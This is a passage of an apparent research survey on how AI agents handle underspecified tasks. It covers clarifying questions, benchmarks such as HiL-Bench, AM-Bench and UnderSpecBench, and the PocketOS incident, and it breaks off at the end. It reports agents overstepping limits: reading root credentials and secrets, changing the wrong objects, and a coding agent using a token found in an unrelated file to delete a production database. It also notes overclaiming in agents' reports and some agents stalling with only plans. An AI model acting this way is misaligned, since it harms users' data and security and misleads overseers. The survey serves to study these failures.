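The paper also argues that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most, but this claim depends on two figures that it reports inconsistently. The text says that 65% of the 112 reports lacked the expected behavior and 33% lacked error information, while the table reverses these figures. If the table is correct, the information people omit most often is also the most important.

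Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, Clariti, to ask questions before the coding agent starts work. They rewarded questions that were specific to the report, not already answered in it, answerable by a user, and about the kinds of information with the highest Shapley values. They tested Clariti on 250 shortened reports with simulated users.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Answerable (%) | Bugs fixed (%) |
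|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 33.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 35.6 |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| Clariti, no reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 34.1 | 24.4 |
| Clariti, no reward for important information | 2.2 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 0 | – | 41.6 |

Clariti did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The 1.2 percentage point difference between them is only three bugs. Even so, nearly two thirds of each model's questions asked for something the user couldn't supply or had already supplied.

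When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, Clariti hardly helped. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano asked more questions, about the same share of them were answerable, and the agent fixed five percentage points more bugs with its help.

The experiments also show that asking more questions doesn't reliably help. As the number of questions rose, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success rate levelled off. But the number of questions is a crude measure of the burden on users. In one example, GPT-5 nano asked for the exact build commands, the workflow and any custom scripts in a single question, which could take someone half an hour to answer.

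### From ranking questions to HiL-Bench

Researchers studied clarifying questions before language models could carry out long tasks. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), Rao and Daumé ranked such questions in 2018 by the expected value of perfect information. This measure is the value of information when the answer is fully reliable.

Later researchers tested whether models could recognise that a request was unclear. *AmbigQA* (2020) used factual questions with more than one reasonable reading, and *ClariQ* (2020) used open-ended conversations. *QuestBench* (2025) gave models reasoning problems with missing information and asked them to identify the question that would make each problem solvable.

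Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiL-Bench* that such tests differ from real work because there is usually only one gap, it is visible from the start, and the agent isn't penalized for asking too many questions. They built their own test from 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that require writing a database query to answer a question. Human experts planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, three to five in each. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but "quick" isn't defined. In another, the request concerns schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

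In HiL-Bench, the agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question targets one of the planted gaps, the colleague supplies the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The colleague rejects overly broad questions and fills at most one gap per question, so HiL-Bench gives no credit for scoping questions either.

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the planted gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

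Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, each resolving one gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

The table gives Ask-F1 and pass@3, all in per cent.

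| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 18.8 | 72 | 3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86 | 17 | 28.7 | 64 | 2 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 52.7 | 88 | 7 | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62.0 | 69 | 12 | 28.2 |

These scores are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it, so it can resolve most gaps and still fail most tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 62% chance of resolving each, it resolves all four in about 15% of attempts. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in three attempts about 38% of the time, which happens to be Claude's score.

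On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but the highest pass rate. It asked 4.7 questions per task, and only 28% of them were relevant. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is a poor fit for the backup task. Missing a question there could lose a client's data, which is worse than taking a few minutes of the engineer's time with unnecessary questions.

Newer models do far better, though even the best still fail about a fifth of the tasks. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. These figures are apparently pass@3 for both kinds of task combined. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24% in the text on the same page.

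### Why an agent can't ask everything at the start

An agent may need to explore a task before it can ask the right questions. Elfeki and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could ask all its questions first on the database tasks. They gave it the task description and the simulated colleague, but no way to inspect the database, run a query or look up how the business defines its terms. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it could explore.

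Recall fell least for contradictions, because the task description often contained both conflicting statements. It fell much more for missing and ambiguous information. For example, a request for a school's "overall" rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Elfeki and colleagues planted gaps in the requirements that appear only during the work. The difference between 11% and 63% may well be smaller in ordinary jobs. But the backup task has gaps like these too. The engineer's instruction doesn't indicate that newer backups might depend on an older one, and the agent would learn this only from the backup software's settings.

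Exploring also carries the risk that the agent keeps exploring when it should ask. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step research questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent answers by searching the web. The questions contain 463 ambiguities in total. For instance, several people or films may fit the description at one step, and only the simulated user knows which one is meant.

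The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when its prompt contained no warning about ambiguity. Tao and colleagues also looked at what the agents did at the ambiguous steps, averaging the figures over nine models.

| What the agent did | Steps completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4 |
| Guessed after little searching | 56.5 |
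| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9 |

The agents chose for themselves how to proceed, so the steps that led to repeated searching may have been harder. That could explain why agents that searched repeatedly did slightly worse than those that guessed early. It is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between guessing and asking, which appeared in every model. Searching could not have settled these ambiguities, because only the user knew the answer.

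Noticing that a question is needed and asking a good one turned out to be separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 95% of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and only 61% of its requests for clarification got it to the next step. A prompt that warned the agents about ambiguity made them much better at spotting ambiguity, but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

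The agents were generally better at spotting a false statement in the question than a description that fitted several things. A false statement conflicts with what the agent finds, but an agent that picks the wrong match for a description, such as the wrong film, can continue without finding any contradiction.

### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati and colleagues measured how much the timing of an answer matters. They used 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues. The agent couldn't ask for the missing information. A message beginning with words such as "By the way" supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took. In comparison runs, the agent either had the full instruction or never got the missing information. They tested four models, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

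They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, they put the value of learning it then at no more than

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where VOI(0) is its value at the start. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so they predicted that an answer about the goal would lose its value quickly. An input, such as the location of a file, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it unaided.

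The table gives pass@3 as a proportion, for two of the three benchmarks they used.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
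| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, whose tasks took 6 to 20 actions, information about the goal helped almost as much after the first action or two as it did in the original instruction. By 30% of the way through, most of the benefit was gone. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet and meant CSV, but the models assumed JSON. When told the right format 10% of the way through, they produced the right file. When told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Information about the inputs helped less at the start, but its benefit faded more gradually and was gone by 70%.

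These results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the midpoint is worse than never asking. On MCP-Atlas, late information was clearly worse than none only when it concerned inputs and came 90% of the way through (0.25 against 0.33). On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints always beat none. Learning of a constraint raised pass@3 from 0.56 to 0.68 even at 90%.

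The samples are also small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 for goals on MCP-Atlas is a difference of five out of 18 combinations of task and model. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, the agents failed most tasks even with the full instruction, so timing made little visible difference.

The two benchmarks probably differ because a programmer can go back and change code. The inequality treats earlier actions as impossible to undo, which is too pessimistic for code repair, where only the final version has to pass the tests, but realistic for deleting backups. If the agent learns about the seven-year contract 90% of the way through the task, the information is useful only if the protected backups are in the last 10%. An agent needs to learn about a constraint on an irreversible action before taking that action, however far through the task it comes.

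When agents chose when to ask, they asked about goals later than would have been best. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany in which they let three models ask questions and told them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, starting halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

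### A practical order for questions

HiL-Bench suggests that an agent should explore before it asks, and the timing study suggests that it should ask early. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the timing study, Gulati and colleagues gave agents the information without being asked, so they measured when an answer is useful. In HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues measured when an agent can work out what to ask. An agent can usually tell from the instruction alone whether the goal is unclear, and the goal is what it most needs to know early. It often has to explore before it can tell which inputs and constraints are missing. Exploring doesn't commit the agent to anything if it only reads.

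So a sensible order is to settle the goal first, then explore without changing anything, and then ask about the remaining gaps in batches, each before the steps that depend on the answers. None of these studies tested this whole order, but each part has some support.

In the backup task, the agent could start by asking the engineer how much space she needs, by when, and who else relies on the backups. It would then read the deletion schedule, the legal register, the test calendar and the backup software's settings, and list the files it proposes to delete. Suppose it finds a script that copies one client's backups to a second disk every month, and forty clients with blank rows in the deletion schedule. The agent could now send two messages.

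- To the engineer: "Does 'old' mean more than a year old? Who set up the monthly copy for this client?"
- To each account manager: "These are your clients' backups that I plan to delete. Have you agreed to keep any of them?"

Asking questions in a batch spares people repeated interruptions. Gulati and colleagues cite research on office work which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks. They also cite a 2008 study of interrupted work subtitled "More Speed and Stress". The questions in a batch should still be short and separate, because people may answer only the first part of a compound question.

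The list of files matters as much as the questions, because people can often recognise a mistake in a plan that they wouldn't have thought to warn against. When Tang and colleagues had people work with an agent on 22 planning tasks, 33% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. After people rejected plans and the agent revised them up to twice, the figure fell to 8%. Those people had software that checked each plan, but the engineer doesn't, so the agent needs the account managers to check the list before it deletes anything.

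The agent may have to ask again later. If it opens a client's folder and finds that the newest backup is damaged, the older ones may be the only good copies left. Nobody could have answered a question about that at the start, so the agent should leave the folder alone and ask about it in the next batch of questions.

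## Acting while some constraints are unknown

An agent won't find every constraint by searching and asking before it has to start work. An account manager may be on holiday, or nobody may remember why a script copies one client's backups every month. If tonight's backup needs the space, the agent has to act before it knows all the rules.

### What happens when nobody mentions a rule

Huang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with AM-Bench, a set of 48 tasks such as setting folder permissions, scheduling a meeting and writing a sales report. Each task has a complete version and six others, in which only one of the goal, the context or the constraints is ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, a total of 20,160 runs.

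The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them. A run counted as successful if the agent finished the task and met every constraint in the complete version, including any missing from its own version. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
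| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

When the constraints were left out of the instructions, agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but they almost always broke a rule. Across all 20 combinations of model and harness, no run finished the task without breaking one. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to create a storage bucket, a container for files in the cloud. Using the Codex harness, it created the bucket every time, with or without the constraints. When the constraints were missing, it also read an account profile and the root credentials, which it was supposed to leave alone.

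In 80% of the runs with a missing goal, by contrast, the agent broke no rule but didn't finish the task. The user notices this kind of failure quickly because there is no result, and the agent often says what it needs. One agent that had to set folder permissions inspected the existing policy, then asked for "the desired permission configuration and required final action" without changing anything.

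When a constraint is missing, the result can look perfect even if the agent did something it should not have. In a task to summarize a website's access log, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 12 reports, six from the complete instruction and six from a version with ambiguous constraints. All 12 were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had read secret material in some of the runs, so a user who checked only the report could not have told which runs those were.

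These results also qualify the advice to explore before asking. Many of AM-Bench's constraints forbid opening confidential material, so an agent can break them just by reading. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the exposure of a password that an agent has read and logged.

### Why the agents' questions would have helped so little

Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents would have gained if somebody had answered their questions. They took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. The gain in success is therefore

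gain = (share of runs with a question) × (success with complete instructions − success observed),

with both success rates taken over the runs that contained a question. For missing constraints, that is 0.049 × (0.648 − 0), or about 3.2 percentage points. For missing goals, the gain was 24.1 points.

Most of the difference comes from how rarely the agents asked. When constraints were missing, they asked in only one run in twenty, presumably because they had a goal and some inputs and saw nothing wrong. In the runs where they did ask, complete instructions would have led to success about 65% of the time, only slightly below the figure for missing goals.

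The 3.2-point estimate may still be too high. It includes any question about the task, so an agent that asked only about the file format is counted as having learned every missing rule. It also leaves out anything the agent did before asking, such as opening the credentials.

### Whether it is fair to mark agents against unstated rules

One could object that nobody can obey a rule they have never heard of, so a success rate of zero shows only that the rules were well hidden. AM-Bench's scheduling task gives this objection some support. The complete version forbids the agent to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet contains protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops both the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the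 packet is following its instructions, and a careful new employee might well do the same.

The score measures whether the user got what they needed, not whether the agent was to blame. If a contractor reads a company's root credentials, the company has to replace them even if nobody told the contractor to keep out. The agents also didn't need the forbidden material. With complete instructions, they finished 77% of the tasks almost entirely without it, so an agent that habitually opens only what it needs could have followed the rules without knowing them.

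Both points seem right. The zero is a fair measure of the effect of a user forgetting the rule, but a poor measure of the agents' judgement, because the prompt in the example steers them towards the mistake. The ambiguous version is a better test of judgement. In the scheduling task, its instructions are not to retrieve anything clearly secret and to decide whether a related profile is needed. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents kept to them in 46.6% of runs. Even a hint of a rule therefore made a large difference, but agents still broke a constraint in more than half of the runs.

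### Vague targets and dangerous systems

UnderSpecBench (Ji et al., July 2026) tests how agents behave when the instruction is vague about what to change. It contains 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each task is worded in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system (two levels). The files, tools and correct action are the same for every wording of a task.

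The agents ran commands without asking for approval. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the right object and nothing else. Ji and colleagues counted a boundary violation when an agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task required.

When the agent acted on an instruction that named the target exactly, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest targets, this rate fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent told to sort out a particular branch can often guess what to do with it, but an agent told only to delete a branch still doesn't know which one.

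The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

The abstract's range for boundary violations, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The table gives both percentages for each of the five combinations of harness and model.

| Harness and model | Acted | Violations, all runs | Violations, when it acted | Safe successes, all runs | Asked, all runs |
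|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 19.8 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 36.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 21.4 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 15.5 | 31.8 |

DeepSeek V4 committed the most violations overall because it acted so often, but it was no more likely than the other models to commit one when it acted. Neither set of figures predicts how often agents make such mistakes in practice, since most of the prompts were deliberately vague and several of the models are small.

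Ji and colleagues explain the results by what each kind of vagueness gives the agent to ask about. If three branches fit the description, the agent can see all three and ask which one the user means. An agent warned that the system is live knows that a mistake would be serious, but has no particular missing detail to ask about. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked only slightly more often on shared systems (47.1%) than on contained ones (42.0%).

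The explanation is plausible, though the study didn't test it directly. The study also used only two levels of danger but four of the target, so the comparison somewhat favours the target. If the explanation is right, a scoping question would help, because danger can prompt an agent to ask one even when no particular fact is missing. For example, an agent that learns it is working on live servers can ask who else relies on them.

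How often agents went further than necessary also depended on the kind of system. When a task involved a single object, such as a ticket or a file, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the area of work. The figure was 60% for tasks involving systems that control deployments and traffic, and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. The last figure is uncertain because the paper lists seven tasks in that area in one place and three in another. Still, the pattern makes sense. If the agent in the backup task deletes one client's old files, a mistake affects only that client. If it shortens the retention setting in the backup software, the software will delete every client's old files every night.

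### The PocketOS deletion

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described it the next day in a post on X. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two sets of login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

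The agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs, to do this. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. In nine seconds, one command deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data was back.

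In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that deletions made on the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

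Ji and colleagues identify the unstated requirement as the limit to staging. Crane's post doesn't quote the instruction, so outsiders can't check its wording, but it quotes some of the agent's standing rules, including not to guess and not to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the second rule didn't literally cover storage volumes. As far as the post shows, no one told the agent that the token was only for domains, either.

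Even a clear order to stay in staging might not have prevented the deletion. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This is weak evidence, because a language model can write a convincing but wrong explanation of its actions. But if the explanation is right, the agent lacked information about the volume as well as a rule about where it could work, and would have treated the deletion as complying with the order.

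### A procedure for acting on assumptions

An agent can work in a way that reduces the harm from breaking rules it doesn't know about. None of the studies above tested the following procedure as a whole, but the PocketOS case shows why most of the steps matter.

1. *Prefer steps that can be undone.* The agent can move old backups to cheaper storage instead of deleting them. Moving them to another folder on the same disk would be just as easy to undo, but it wouldn't free any space.
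2. *Narrow the scope.* It should work on one named client's files at a time and leave settings that affect everyone alone. It should also use only the access it received for the task. A token that turns up in an unrelated file doesn't come with permission to use it.
3. *Preview the effect.* Besides doing a dry run, the agent should find out what else uses the files it would change, which at PocketOS would have meant checking which environments shared the volume.
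4. *Back up somewhere else.* A copy on the same volume disappears along with the original, as PocketOS's backups did. The agent should restore a file from the copy before relying on it.
5. *Record the assumptions next to the actions that depend on them.* For example: "I took 'old' to mean more than a year old, and assumed that former clients have no right to their backups. I moved these 212 files and can move them back until Friday."
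6. *Pause before anything that can't be undone.* At that point, the agent needs a clear yes from someone in a position to know about the rules, such as the account manager.

Railway's product already supports some of this. Abdelwahab describes "staged changes", which collect edits by an agent or a person so that someone can review them together before they take effect.

Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Let *p* be the chance that the deletion breaks a rule, *L* the loss if it does and nobody notices, *d* the chance that somebody notices before the deletion becomes permanent, and *r* the cost of restoring the files. The expected loss is then

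p(1 − d)L + pdr.

Take the earlier figures of 0.15 for *p* and 100 for *L*, and suppose the loss is only 2 if the files are restored. A 48-hour delay that nobody knows about might give a *d* of 0.05, because the client probably won't ask for its old data in that time. The expected loss is then about 14.3, only slightly below the 15 for deleting the files at once. If the agent sends the list to the account managers and they catch the mistake 90% of the time, the expected loss falls to about 1.8. At PocketOS, by contrast, people noticed within minutes, so a delay alone would have been enough.

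### Asking which side effects are allowed

A cautious agent can change only what it has permission to change, as with the closed list of permissions described earlier. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) adds a way for such an agent to choose what to ask about. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch, and the robot may affect a carpet, some doors and some boxes on its way.

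The agent models the world as a set of features. The user has declared some features free to change and others locked. Any feature the user hasn't mentioned may be locked, so the agent leaves it alone unless it learns that the feature is free to change. It starts with the best plan that changes only free features, then asks the user about a limited number of the unmentioned ones to see whether a better plan is allowed.

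To choose a question, the agent considers how much it might regret it. Let *F* be the set of unmentioned features that the user would in fact allow it to change. Let V(*q*, *F*) be the value of the best plan it could safely follow after asking question *q*. Its worst regret is the most it could lose by asking *q* instead of some other question *q′*:

regret(q) = max over q′ and F of [V(q′, F) − V(q, F)].

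The agent asks the question with the smallest worst regret, which is why the method is called minimax regret.

Suppose the agent in the backup task knows it is allowed to clear the test server, which would free 2 terabytes. Three other changes would free more space, but nobody has said whether they are allowed. Deleting former clients' backups would free another 7 terabytes, removing the monthly copies would free 3, and stronger compression would free 1 but make restoring files slower. The agent can ask about one of them.

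| Ask about | Total freed if allowed | Total freed if not | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former clients' backups | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Monthly copies | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Stronger compression | 3 | 2 | 7 |

If the agent asks about the former clients' backups, the worst case is that it is not allowed to delete them but could have removed the monthly copies. It then frees 2 terabytes when it could have freed 5, a regret of 3. If it asks about the monthly copies or compression instead, the answer might be no when it could have deleted the former clients' backups, a regret of 7. So it should ask about the former clients' backups.

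A simpler rule, called maximin, picks the option whose worst result is best. It can't choose among the three questions here, because each leaves the agent with 2 terabytes if the answer is no. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) studied a related problem, in which a system asks people what they value, and found that plans chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best possible plan than those chosen by maximin.

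Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is, which is useful when the agent can't estimate the odds but wasteful when it can. If there is only a 5% chance that the agent is allowed to delete former clients' backups, asking about them gains 0.35 terabytes on average. Asking about the monthly copies, where the chance of a yes is even, gains 1.5 terabytes.

As with asking in unfamiliar situations, the agent doesn't have to think of a retention clause itself, but the method still depends on who answers. The engineer might mistakenly say that the protected client's backups can be changed.

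Whether an agent can discover an unknown constraint also depends on which features it tracks. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) notes that methods for learning about side effects from feedback generally assume that the agent's description of the world already includes the relevant features. An agent that records the backup files but not the dependencies between them would never ask about those dependencies.

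One way to address this is to change the surroundings so that the agent does less harm even if it remains unaware of a constraint. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, which someone could prevent by covering the rug. Railway similarly delayed deletions, which protects data whether or not an agent knows which rule it is breaking.

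Sometimes no useful plan avoids all the unmentioned features. For example, if the company had no test server, the agent could not safely delete anything. A 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, gives an algorithm for this case. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### When caution costs too much

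In UnderSpecBench, the agents that acted least also did less of the work correctly. DeepSeek V4 succeeded safely in 36.8% of all runs, compared with about 20% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in either harness. Some of the restraint was useful, since many of the instructions were too vague to follow. But holding back helps more when the agent also asks a question. Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode ended 25.7% of its runs with only a plan, an analysis or a dry run, which left the user with neither a finished task nor a question to answer.

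Too many pauses can also make each pause less effective. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, but someone who has clicked "yes" a dozen times may not read the next prompt, even if it is about deleting a client's data. People have more reason to read the prompts if the agent pauses only before actions it can't undo.

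Waiting can do permanent damage too. If tonight's backup fails, a client whose server breaks down the next morning may lose a day's work. So if the account managers have gone home, the agent shouldn't just wait for a reply. It could clear the test server, which it knows is allowed, and check whether the 2 terabytes will be enough for the night. If not, it could move some of the doubtful backups to cheaper storage and leave the permanent deletions until the account managers reply.

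## Admitting limits and declining a task

The next morning, the account managers may reply that they don't know whether anyone promised to keep the doubtful backups. The agent then has to decide how much of the task it can responsibly finish and how to describe the rest.

### Five ways to end a task

An agent that can't simply finish the job has five options, which leave the engineer in very different positions.

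- *Declining.* The agent does none of the work, explains why and doesn't plan to resume.
- *Waiting.* It has asked somebody a question and holds back the steps that depend on the answer.
- *Delivering a part.* It finishes what is safe and hands back the rest.
- *Delivering a proposal.* It works out exactly what it would do, but leaves the decision to someone else.
- *Finishing with stated limits.* It does the whole task and reports what it assumed and couldn't check.

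| Outcome | A mistake would be | Can anyone answer? | Delay would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Serious and permanent | No, or the answer is already no | Less harmful than a mistake |
| Waiting | Serious and permanent | Yes, and soon | Cheap |
| Delivering a part | Serious for only some of the work | Perhaps later | Expensive for the safe part |
| Delivering a proposal | Serious and permanent | Someone can judge a plan | Tolerable |
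| Finishing with stated limits | Small or easy to undo | Not in time | Expensive |

Declining is appropriate when a record already forbids the action. Many of the models in ClosureBench asked for more information in such cases, which wastes people's time. Agents seldom decline. In UnderSpecBench, they refused in at most 2.5% of runs.

Waiting works only if the question has reached someone who can answer it. The agent should also say what it will do if no reply comes. Huang and colleagues point out that waiting for a necessary answer can be appropriate even though AM-Bench records the task as incomplete, so the completion rate alone makes careful agents look worse than they are.

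Delivering a part is often better than either finishing or declining. Let *bᵢ* be the benefit of deleting one group of backups, *pᵢ* the chance that a rule protects it and *Lᵢ* the loss if it does. An agent that decides separately about each group can expect a net benefit of

Σ max(0, bᵢ − pᵢLᵢ),

which is never less than it would get by deleting everything or nothing. Here is an example with invented figures.

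| Backups | Benefit | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clients with a date in the deletion schedule | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Former clients with blank rows | 15 | 30 | −15 |

Deleting everything has a net benefit of 10, while deleting only the first two groups has a net benefit of 25. This calculation assumes that the groups don't depend on each other, so it would be wrong if a former client's old backup held data that someone else's newer backup needed.

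### When nobody knows the missing requirement

Suppose nobody at the company has noticed that Sunday's restore test depends on an old file. Everyone the agent asks will say they know of no reason to keep the file. In the ask-or-act rule, *q* is then zero for every person, so neither asking nor waiting helps.

The agent can still work in a way that lets people notice a mistake while they can undo it. If it moves the old files to cheaper storage and leaves them there until after Sunday, the restore test will fail, and the company will learn about the requirement while it can still move the files back. This wouldn't work for the seven-year contract, which might not matter to anyone until the sixth year.

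If the deletion has to be permanent, the agent needs someone with authority over what the company could lose to accept the risk. That person doesn't have to know whether another requirement exists. So the agent would ask, "I can't find out whether anything else needs these files, and I can't restore them once I delete them. Should I go ahead?" rather than "Does anything else need these files?" The head of operations could answer that, though perhaps the engineer could not. If nobody will accept the risk, the agent should decline that part of the task.

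### What an agent can truthfully say about completeness

An agent can seldom support the claim "I met every requirement". Let *R* be the set of requirements that really apply and *C* the set that the agent checked. The agent may know that it met everything in *C*, but the claim also needs

R ⊆ C,

and a requirement the agent has never thought of is outside *C* without leaving any sign. The claim is reasonable when someone has closed the list in advance, for example by agreeing that a program is finished when it passes twelve particular tests. Nobody has made such a list for the backup task.

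The agent can instead report which kinds of requirement it checked, where and when it looked, and what it assumed. It might write, "This morning I checked the legal department's register for retention terms and the test calendar for planned restores. I assumed that former clients have no right to their backups." The engineer can check the first sentence against the agent's log and correct the second. The agent should write "I found no retention term in the register" rather than "No retention term applies," which may be false because the register only covers contracts signed since 2020.

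Agents often get even these modest statements wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files fit in each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

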